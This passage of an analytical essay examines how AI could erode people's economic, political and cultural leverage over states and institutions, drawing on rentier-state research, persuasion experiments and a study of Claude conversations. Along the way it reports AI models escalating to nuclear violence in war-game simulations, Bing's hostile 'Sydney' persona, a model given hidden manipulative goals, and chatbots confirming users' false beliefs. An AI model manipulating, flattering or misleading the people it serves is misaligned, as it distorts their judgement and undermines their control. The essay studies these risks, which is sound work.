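Most governments depend largely on their citizens' taxes, and most people pay without anyone forcing them. If a state taxes all income at the same rate and wages make up 60% of national income, it loses 6% of its revenue when a tenth of workers stop paying in protest. In the forty-year country, where wages end up at 4% of national income, the same protest would reduce revenue by only 0.4%. If five computing companies paid the rest in equal shares, each could withhold about 19% of revenue, so the government would have to answer to them and no longer to its workers.

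Soldiers and police can refuse orders. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly, and enough members got into the building to vote down martial law within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon four months later, it credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the passivity of the soldiers and police. Automated forces would hesitate only if someone had designed them to. A well-designed system might refuse unlawful orders more reliably than a frightened conscript, but the government buying it might not want that feature. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could help a state stop protests before they grow.

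Officials have a similar power, since they could resist the minister who wanted claims refused on flimsy grounds. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to like AI administrators because they don't take bribes, build up their own power bases, or object on grounds of conscience. Citizens would benefit from the first two, and a claimant whose official dislikes her might well prefer an AI. But AI could also make the law so complex that people need AI to understand it, and politicians might start asking AI what the law is. Someone who wanted to challenge a decision would then depend on the same kind of system that had made it.

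A state can become less answerable to its citizens without looking repressive. In the milder scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, crime falls, petty corruption declines and public services improve, while citizens find it harder to change anything.

### How war widened political rights

The historical case for the argument comes largely from the sociologist Charles Tilly. In *Warmaking and Statemaking as Organized Crime* (1982), he compared governments to protection rackets, because they often charge people for protection from dangers they created themselves. European kings needed armies to defeat their rivals, and they paid for them by borrowing and taxing. In 1522, for instance, Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from Paris merchants at 12.5% to fight the emperor Charles V. During the Napoleonic Wars, British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income.

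When rulers met resistance to collecting all this, they bargained, protecting particular groups in return for money and cooperation. These bargains left rulers "vulnerable to courts, to assemblies, to withdrawals of credit", though nobody had set out to create representative government. Kulveit and colleagues extend the account to modern states, which needed educated workers and willing soldiers and so had reasons to build schools and widen political rights.

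Tilly thought states could also skip the bargaining. Many newer states got their weapons and training from foreign patrons, so their armies grew powerful without making concessions to the population. Oil exporters could pay for armies without bargaining at home, and Tilly compared them to Spain when it was receiving riches from America. He warned that the evidence was thin, and said that applying the European story to the contemporary world "resembles walking on water".

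Boucoyannis, among others, disputes even the European story, arguing that representative institutions failed where rulers were weak and the groups they bargained with were strong. If so, popular leverage may have done less to create parliaments than Tilly thought, and its loss may be less of a threat to them.

### Oil and democracy

Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens, are the nearest thing to a test. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to examine whether states that relied more on oil exports scored lower on a 0-to-10 democracy scale five years later. Ross allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the state's earlier democracy score.

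Reliance on oil exports was associated with less democracy. A state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would score about 1.5 points lower on democracy because of it. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private sellers instead of the government.

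The effect was much larger in poor countries. In Ross's model, a new field that exports $10 billion of oil a year costs a country of 20 million people:

- 0.93 points if average income was $800 a year
- 0.54 points if it was $1,720
- 0.16 points if it was $8,000

Large discoveries had no discernible effect in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Ross also tested three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support. They can also spend more on police and soldiers. And oil can make a country richer without the changes in education and work that tend to produce democracy. Ross found at least limited support for each, so the loss of taxpayers' leverage is probably only part of what happens in these states.

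A serious difficulty is that oil-rich countries may be undemocratic for reasons that predate their oil. To address this, Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to hold back democracy. Ross had already reported, in a footnote to the 2001 article, that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant in a comparison of this kind.

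Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil in non-Western countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Andersen and Ross found that oil had no strong effect on democracy before this change but a strong one from about 1980, even when they compared each country with itself over time. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with it. This timing supports the erosion view, because the strong effect appeared once governments received more of the profits.

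Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, are more sceptical. They note that Latin American oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, and that the major producers Indonesia and Mexico did so at the end of the century. In their view, any curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Even there, they no longer find one after correcting for survivorship bias, which arises when the data include only states that survived. They think oil may even have helped some new democracies last.

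Oil money has probably helped some autocrats stay in power, but it doesn't have the same effect everywhere. Most of this research is also about whether autocracies become democratic, whereas the erosion view depends on established democracies decaying, and the evidence that oil causes that is weak. But every oil state has needed people to staff its ministries and army, so the history of these states doesn't show what happens when a government can do without those people too.

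### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) extend the comparison to AI. They write that governments and companies look after people for two reasons: people bring in money, and they can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or revolting. Once AI does the work, the first reason disappears. A school no longer pays for itself through its pupils' future taxes, so the state has no financial reason to employ human teachers, even if parents still want them.

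Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to prepare for needing productive citizens again. AI keeps improving, and it could also replace the people who administer and defend the state. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes brought in 11.5% of the average OECD state's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. It would be a warning sign if the share from taxes on AI companies approached those oil shares.

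But voting belongs to the second reason, and AI doesn't take away people's votes merely by doing their work. If parents can still vote a government out, it will fund schools even at a loss. For the curse to take hold in a democracy, something must also weaken elections, perhaps political spending by the companies that fund the state, or pressure from abroad. Drago and Laine think that a country that taxed AI to give everyone an income could fall behind countries that didn't.

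*The Intelligence Curse* also quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income, slightly above $8,000 a person in the two decades to 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they fear revolt, and Oman's rulers had fought a long rebellion in the province of Dhofar. Omanis had little say in government but could still threaten it. Their position resembles relative disempowerment, while much of Equatorial Guinea's population is closer to absolute disempowerment. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect anyone against a state with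 AI surveillance and armed drones.

Accounts of the analogy sometimes exaggerate. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes that governments tax AI before they lose the incentive to help citizens, describes most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That is wrong, and hard to reconcile with Oman's fall in child mortality. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of Drago and Laine's examples, is also a poor one. They cite its $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but untapped minerals don't fund a government, and the country has been through devastating wars.

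### Why Norway escaped

Norway has an oil fund worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person, and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. Drago and Laine attribute this to the institutions Norway had before it found oil. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable and mostly honest officials, working courts and an active press. They also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many other ways for a comparison to prove that institutions made the difference. The objection is fair for those two countries, but Masi and Ricciuti's study and Ross's results for rich countries also suggest that institutions matter.

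Norway's success is encouraging for the absorption view because most of the countries now leading in AI adoption are, like Norway, rich, and many are old democracies. But the Norwegian state has always needed its citizens. It gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it still drafts young men and women. Its success is therefore good evidence that strong institutions can survive a windfall, but much weaker evidence that they could survive if the state no longer needed taxpayers or soldiers.

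### People whom the state doesn't need

Pensioners can protect themselves by voting, but rich states also spend heavily on children and on people too disabled ever to work. A self-interested government might spend on children because most of them will work one day. It is hard to explain the care of severely disabled people by what the state gets in return.

Kulveit and colleagues could reply that disabled people have relatives who vote, work and pay taxes. History gives this reply some support. During the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of them patients in public institutions, and the Supreme Court upheld the practice in 1927. People with no leverage of their own did badly when few others spoke up for them. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would be in the same economic position as those patients, with no working majority to speak up for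 them. But they would still be a majority of voters, which institutionalised patients never were.

Governments have also extended rights for reasons that have little to do with armies or taxes. In 1893, New Zealand's all-male parliament gave women the vote in peacetime, after campaigners collected nearly 32,000 signatures. In 1867, Britain's Conservatives roughly doubled the electorate, partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals. Parties that compete for votes can gain from enfranchising people, regardless of what else those people provide.

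Rights can also outlast the conditions that produced them. States may have widened the vote because they needed mass armies. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, but neither took the vote away from anyone as a result. This is some of the best evidence for the absorption view on this question, because citizens kept their rights after losing a real source of leverage.

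The reply is that both countries went on needing workers, taxpayers and officials. So far, people have staffed and funded every state that protected the old, the disabled and those who were never conscripted. Courts have no troops of their own, so they rely on clerks, police officers and soldiers to carry out their rulings, as happened when South Korea's court removed Yoon. That episode supports both sides, since the constitution worked, but partly because the soldiers sent to parliament did not try very hard to stop the vote to lift martial law.

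History therefore can't settle what would happen if every form of dependence on citizens ended at once, though it suggests that states can stay answerable after losing one. A law requiring judges, election officials and the officers who command troops to be human might also preserve a good deal of protection with relatively few people, but only if those people kept the knowledge and authority to refuse.

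### Drafting rules with AI

Some governments have begun to use AI to write rules. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days, and said Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. Officials apparently believed that AI could do 80% to 90% of the work (Ascher, 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*). The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that was still unpublished, Undark (2026) reported.

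Many people could still change or reject Gemini's draft. Staff could rewrite it, and White House reviewers could send it back. After that, American law generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments, and courts can strike down a rule that the agency can't justify. In principle, this is like the first stage at the benefits office, where the AI only drafts the letter.

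How well the checks work depends on whether people can keep up with the drafts. Federal agencies already use AI to categorise public comments. If AI both writes a rule and sorts the objections to it, officials may learn what is wrong with the rule only from another AI's summary. *Wildly irresponsible*, an article about the plan, repeats ProPublica's report that staff would eventually be left to monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". The department's *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), issued in August, contains directives that its agencies must follow throughout the life of an AI system.

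The United Arab Emirates has more ambitious plans. In April 2025 it announced an office that would use AI to help write laws and suggest changes to existing ones, and it expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. Its cabinet and rulers can reject whatever the system proposes. Ordinary citizens have little say, but this was already true because the national assembly mainly advises. AI mostly reduces the government's dependence on lawyers and officials. The Emirates are also one of the oil states from which scholars developed the idea of the rentier state, so the two kinds of independence from citizens may soon occur together there.

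In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement and promised that it would make government tenders free of corruption. The appointment was largely symbolic. The decree that created the post made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so an elected politician can still overrule it and voters know whom to blame. The title matters less than the official reason for it, which was to remove human discretion because officials had abused it. Many citizens may find that attractive.

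These cases are evidence of what governments want to do, but they don't yet show that AI has made any government less answerable. Robodebt also shows that an ordinary formula can do a great deal of harm without AI.

### Armies and rival states

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay, although competitive pressure is probably strongest there. A regulator could protect the careful travel insurer by making its rivals review their claims too. But a country that insists on human approval for every military decision might lose a war, and no regulator can make its rivals do the same. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to push states to adopt AI early and aggressively.

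*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American strategy in which AI organises and analyses incoming information so that commanders can act faster. Part of the plan connects the system with nuclear command and communications. Commanders still decide, but they rely on what the AI has selected, like the official who starts from the agent's recommendation, and they probably have much less time.

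Fujimoto and Benz also discuss simulations by Rivera and colleagues, who had five language models play the leaders of imaginary nations. All five tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Role-playing tests are weak evidence about how a military would use such systems, but they are a reason to keep people involved.

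A state can't easily prove to its rivals that it has kept people involved. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, inspectors measured the neutrons given off by two Soviet missiles to tell them apart, because they looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that inspectors have no comparable test for AI. A drone that needs an officer's permission to fire may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight.

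A government might therefore automate its army only because it fears its neighbour is doing the same. The army would then need fewer soldiers, so a later president who wanted to close the parliament would have to persuade fewer people.

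## How AI could weaken people's influence over culture and their own judgement

Even if a president has an automated army, citizens still talk to one another, and what they believe about a postponed election limits what the president can do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken this influence too. They treat culture as a third large system alongside the economy and the state, and include beliefs, values and habits in it as well as art and media. In their view, culture has served people partly because it could not exist without them.

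### Why ideas have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the theory of cultural evolution, which explains how ideas and practices spread, change and die out as people copy one another. Some ideas spread because they help people, such as a recipe for good bread that neighbours share. Others spread by exploiting people, such as a chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who doesn't copy it.

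Both kinds need people to carry them, which limits the harm they can do. Someone who suffers from a practice may give it up, and a community that a practice has ruined can't pass it on. Celibacy need not harm anyone, but the decline of the Shakers, a Christian sect that required it, shows how much a way of life can depend on having people to carry it on. The Shakers had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America. They had no children of their own, so they depended on converts and on children they took in, and today only a handful remain.

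Part of this account is well established. Since the 1980s, researchers such as Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson have shown that people copy selectively, for example from those who seem successful, and that harmful practices can spread this way. It is less certain how well competition between groups eliminates such practices. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of how often groups in New Guinea had died out to estimate that a single beneficial practice would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through such competition. If so, people's willingness to drop ideas that hurt them has probably protected them more than competition between groups has.

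Kulveit and colleagues conjecture that once AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read and hear, culture will begin to favour whatever they handle easily, whether or not it is good for people. An ideology that ruined its followers could then outlast them, because AI systems would go on spreading it.

An early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues, who give this example, say that Sydney did little harm. It is also a weak example of culture spreading without people, because people made Sydney famous by sharing what they found funny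 or alarming.

A less speculative version of the argument is that, even if people still choose what to pass on, AI can produce and test material much faster than they can. A campaign that once compared two slogans could compare thousands, and some of the winners might work by exploiting people's weaknesses. People would have less time to learn to recognise each new trick.

It would be hard to tell how much influence people had lost, because culture also shapes what they want. Someone who grew up with AI-made songs might sincerely prefer them. Kulveit and colleagues add that a culture can flourish and lose influence at the same time. They compare the possible future of human culture with the present situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their cultures are marginal in the states where they live. The comparison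 is imperfect, because other people marginalised those cultures, often by force.

### Many uploads and few listeners

*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. But these tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If that share still held, genuine listening to AI tracks could be as low as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

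The fraudsters typically collect royalties by having software repeatedly play tracks that software also made, so no person need ever hear them. This is about as close as music has come to a culture without people, although people still set up the schemes and hope to profit from them. Deezer pays no royalties on such streams when it detects them.

The figures show that releasing large amounts of AI-made work doesn't guarantee an audience. We can't conclude from them that listeners reject it, because Deezer excludes the tracks it detects from its recommendations and its own playlists. A service that owned AI-made music and paid no royalties on it would have a reason to promote it. The figures also leave out songs that musicians wrote with some help from AI.

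Listeners may not know when they are choosing AI music, either. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of people who use streaming services thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% had at least one such track. These are two different groups, and one track among hundreds is enough to count, so the gap exaggerates how much AI music people hear without realising it. Deezer sells its detection software, which gives it a reason to publicise the problem.

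Still, Deezer's response supports the absorption view. It began labelling AI music in 2025 and plans to let users hide it by the end of 2026. *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026) reported that the company will also delete AI tracks linked to fraud or unplayed for months. One company with a commercial motive chose these measures without waiting for a law. But its listeners can influence the result only because Deezer can still tell which songs people made.

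### What people hand over in conversation

People can also let AI influence their judgement directly, by asking it what to believe or do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Sharma and colleagues count a person as disempowered to the extent that:

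- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate
- their value judgements are not authentically their own
- their actions conflict with their values

On this definition, changing your mind or losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS can still go where she wants.

The researchers could not follow people after they closed the chat, so they mostly measured whether a conversation could disempower someone. Claude rated each conversation, so the researchers did not have to read users' messages. For beliefs, a mild case might be Claude failing to correct a small error, and a severe one might be Claude agreeing that the government was plotting against the user. For actions, a mild case might be someone asking whether to send a message now, and a severe one might be someone handing over decisions in many parts of life. Anthropic published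 approximate rates for these cases.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Conversations that could severely distort someone's beliefs are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were the riskiest, and about 8% of them had moderate or severe potential for harm.

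Claude rarely pushed people into this. Users asked whether they were right, whether a partner was manipulative, or exactly what to write, and then usually accepted the answer. About 1 in 5,600 conversations showed signs that someone had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. One user complained that "it wasn't me". About 1 in 2,100 conversations showed signs that someone had adopted a false belief. The true rates may well be higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong.

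Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favourably than average. Their ratings were below average where they seemed to have acted against their values, but above average where they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. This is evidence against the idea that customers will punish bad AI. Training a model simply to please its users might make these conversations more common. However, Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and its scores neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers.

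The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. People may have come to trust Claude with more personal matters, or a different mix of people may have started leaving ratings.

The rates of severe cases are also uncertain. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Because severe cases are rare, even a low error rate matters. If Claude had wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as a severe case of distorted belief, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the cases it marked that way. The study covers one company's chatbot and doesn't compare it with advice from people. Friends also call each other's partners toxic on little evidence, and nobody knows how often a person who asked a friend instead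 of Claude would have ended up worse off.

### AI companions

Some people use AI mainly for company. Sharma and colleagues found severe emotional attachment in about 1 in 1,200 conversations. Where attachment was moderate or severe, people most often used Claude as a substitute for a therapist, and many others treated it as a romantic partner. Some gave it a name, marked anniversaries, and saved files so it would "remember" their shared history. Stronger attachment was associated with greater potential for disempowerment, although lonely or distressed people may be more likely to have both.

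Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companions to spread because they offer unlimited patience and affection, which most people can't get from anyone else. This could greatly help someone who has nobody to talk to at three in the morning. But human friendship has some implicit alignment, because a friend who wants your company has a reason to keep you on good terms with other people, and may tell you when they're tired of hearing about your ex. A companion app's maker needs you to keep paying, which is a much weaker reason to tell you something you don't want to hear.

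### AI against champion debaters

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They stressed self-interest because participants in many experiments only say whether they agree with a claim, which requires no sacrifice. In other experiments, participants are asked to donate a small bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway.

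Most of the experiments in 2025 measured opinions. Lin and colleagues, for example, had AI models argue for candidates in real elections. A model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points. These are large effects for political persuasion, but the models weren't competing with trained human persuaders.

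*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with expert human persuaders. British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

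| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI's lead over the debaters came largely from its speed. It replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers held AI to the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them review their old conversations and see what the AI would have said in their place. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up, which weakens the case for expecting people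 to filter out harmful ideas, though they had the same difficulty with human persuaders.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is small enough to be chance. One conversation evidently does little lasting damage to people's judgement, but nobody yet knows what hundreds of conversations with the same AI would do.

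### When acting has a cost

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, this raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. It also raised donations to the groups behind the petitions, by about 8 pence per person in the first experiment. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The effect on actions was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

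The experiment with debaters and canvassers also included a test with real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. When participants got another £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports a similar comparison of written appeals, in which AI's appeals also raised slightly more than people's.

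People may be harder to sway when more money is at stake. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 participants in an experiment decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Neither ChatGPT's advice nor another person's changed how much they chose to give. But advice is gentler than a fundraising pitch, so the size of the prize may not be the reason.

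None of these experiments directly tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since giving away pennies is not acting against one's interests in the sense they meant. Two other studies come closer. Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct quiz answers while a persuader argued for particular ones. When the persuader's job was to mislead, people answered fewer questions correctly, and so earned less, with AI persuaders than with human ones. But the human persuaders were ordinary online workers with a cash incentive, not trained persuaders. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave a Google model hidden goals in conversations about policy, finance and health with people in Britain, the United States and India. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, including decisions about money, but the researchers compared it with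 information cards, not with human persuaders. They also note that causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical, so the prediction may never be fully tested.

The prediction therefore stands, but the reasoning behind it looks weaker than it did in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that trained people are already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be, and that speed gives machines an advantage in relatively few real tasks. But in text conversations with strangers, AI was more persuasive than some of the best debaters in the world, and speed seems to be a large part of the reason. People probably do become harder to persuade when they have more to lose, but it would be surprising if AI's advantage then vanished completely.

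### Using AI to reason better

People have adapted to manipulative media before. Most email users learned to ignore strangers offering them a share of a fortune, and filters now catch most such messages before anyone sees them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies develop "cultural antibodies" of this kind, but worry that AI will produce new tricks faster than people can learn to spot them. Labelling AI messages may not help much, because Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite evidence that telling people a message came from AI does not make it less persuasive.

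People can also use AI to correct their mistakes. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2024) tested this with about 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and what convinced them of it, and GPT-4 Turbo then responded to their evidence over three rounds of conversation. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. Many researchers had thought it nearly impossible to change these believers' minds with facts. The AI was able to do so partly because it could answer whatever obscure detail each person raised.

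This is good evidence that AI can improve people's judgement, and those who expect AI to erode human control have to take it seriously. But Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also be effective at convincing people of conspiracy theories. Whether AI leaves people better informed will depend heavily on the instructions that companies, campaigns and governments give it.

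It will also depend on what people ask for. In Costello's paid study, the researchers had told the AI to disagree with participants. Anyone can ask a chatbot to find flaws in a cherished belief, but many of the people in the worst conversations that Sharma and colleagues found were asking Claude to confirm what they already thought.

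## Whether societies can notice a loss of control and reverse it

When a chatbot confirms someone's mistake, they may still learn of it from a friend, a newspaper or an unpaid bill. Societies also have several ways to correct mistakes. Governments can regulate companies that mistreat people, journalists can expose bad governments, and voters can remove them. On the absorption view, people who lost influence in one area could use their influence elsewhere to win it back. The erosion view holds that AI could weaken all these safeguards at once, and that some repairs would create new problems.

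### How a repair can shift the burden

Economic, political and cultural power can serve almost any purpose. A newspaper can bring down an honest minister as well as a corrupt one, and a government can protect a monopoly or break it up. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect a loss of human influence in one system to spread to others, for example when companies use their money to shape laws.

Using one system to repair another can also backfire. Kulveit and colleagues add that the state would gain economic leverage over people who lived on redistributed income. It could, for instance, stop paying those who protest. A government could protect people from manipulative AI by policing what circulates online, but it would then have more say over what they hear about the government. Giving voters more direct power would restrain the government, but any influence AI had on voters' beliefs would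 then affect policy more directly.

A loss of control is not inevitable, since people can oppose institutions they depend on. Pensioners, for example, rely on the state and still vote against the government. A harder problem is that the institutions people would use to restore control may be weakening too. Cheap, capable AI appeals to insurers, ministries and lonely teenagers alike, so many parts of society may come to rely on it at the same time without anyone planning it.

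*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral begins with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. As evidence, it claims that social media feeds have radicalised politics and shifted elections. Researchers still disagree about those effects, and the spiral could just as well begin elsewhere. The travel insurer, for example, stopped reviewing claims to save money, not because its managers' values had changed.

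### Two systems that make each other worse

A small model with invented numbers shows when safeguards would be enough. Suppose the economy and the state each have some "drift", meaning the distance between what the system does and what people want. AI adds p to each system's drift every year. People correct existing drift at a rate c, and drift in the other system makes things worse at a rate k:

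yearly change in drift = p − c × (own drift) + k × (the other system's drift)

If both systems have the same drift, it stops growing when it reaches p/(c − k), if c is larger than k. Otherwise it grows without limit. With p = 1 and c = 0.5, drift settles at 2 if the systems don't affect each other (k = 0), at 3.3 if k is 0.2, and at 10 if k is 0.4.

| k | Drift after 1 year | After 5 years | After 20 years | Settles at |
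|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 64 | Never |

After one year, nobody could tell these three societies apart with any realistic measurement, so modest problems in the early years are weak evidence that a society can contain them.

Adding culture as a third system makes the condition stricter, because drift in two other systems then adds to the drift in each one. Even with k at 0.2, drift settles at 10, and it never settles once k reaches 0.25. But correcting one system can also reduce drift in the others, so people wouldn't have to fix everything at once. With only two systems and k at 0.4, doubling the rate of correction in the state alone makes drift in the economy settle at 4.1 instead of 10.

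On the absorption view, c is large. The corrections described so far took from a few weeks, for the Flash Crash and Commonwealth Bank, to more than four years, for Robodebt. On the erosion view, c falls as people lose the skills, money and authority to correct things. If k is 0.2, a fall in c from 0.5 to 0.3 triples the level at which drift settles, from 3.3 to 10, and if c falls to 0.2 or below, drift never settles.

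*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models how institutions lose the capacity to challenge AI. In the model, an institution that delegates every decision loses 8% of this capacity each year, and another 9% if the capacity goes unused. At 8% a year, the capacity (c) would fall from 0.5 to 0.2 in eleven years. In Sahoo's own simulations, institutions pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as a public register for contesting decisions delay this to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent it.

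Sahoo's model reaches a point of no return under every assumption tested, after 8 to 50 years. But capacity in the model's main equation can never rise, whereas real offices can hire and train people. The model illustrates what could happen if they didn't, but it assumes this rather than providing evidence for it.

### What would make the loss permanent

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible", which is a much stronger claim than that people will come to depend on AI. According to Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, it requires that people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and that every realistic means of restoring it is permanently gone. Dependence or a temporary loss of control doesn't meet this standard, and a failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is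 impossible.

The benefits office with three remaining assessors falls far short of this test. It depends on its agent, but a determined government could train forty new assessors in a year or two while the agent kept working. The forty-year country is a harder case. To show that its people had lost control for good, one would have to explain why voters, judges, disobedient officials, rival companies and foreign governments could never restore it.

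People have regained political influence after decades without it. In Poland, the communists lost power after partly free elections in 1989, having ruled for more than four decades. Poles had leverage largely because the state needed their work. Strikes in the Gdańsk shipyard in 1980 forced the government to recognise an independent trade union, Solidarity, and new strikes in 1988 helped persuade it to negotiate. It also mattered that the Soviet Union was no longer willing to intervene militarily. If the shipyards had run without people, workers could not have put pressure on the government by striking there.

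So the erosion view gives good reason to think that one important way to regain control would close, but weaker reason to think that all of them would. The computing companies in the forty-year country might quarrel, for example, and one of them might side with the public. Still, it makes no sense to wait for proof that a loss of control is permanent before trying to prevent it, because by then it would be too late.

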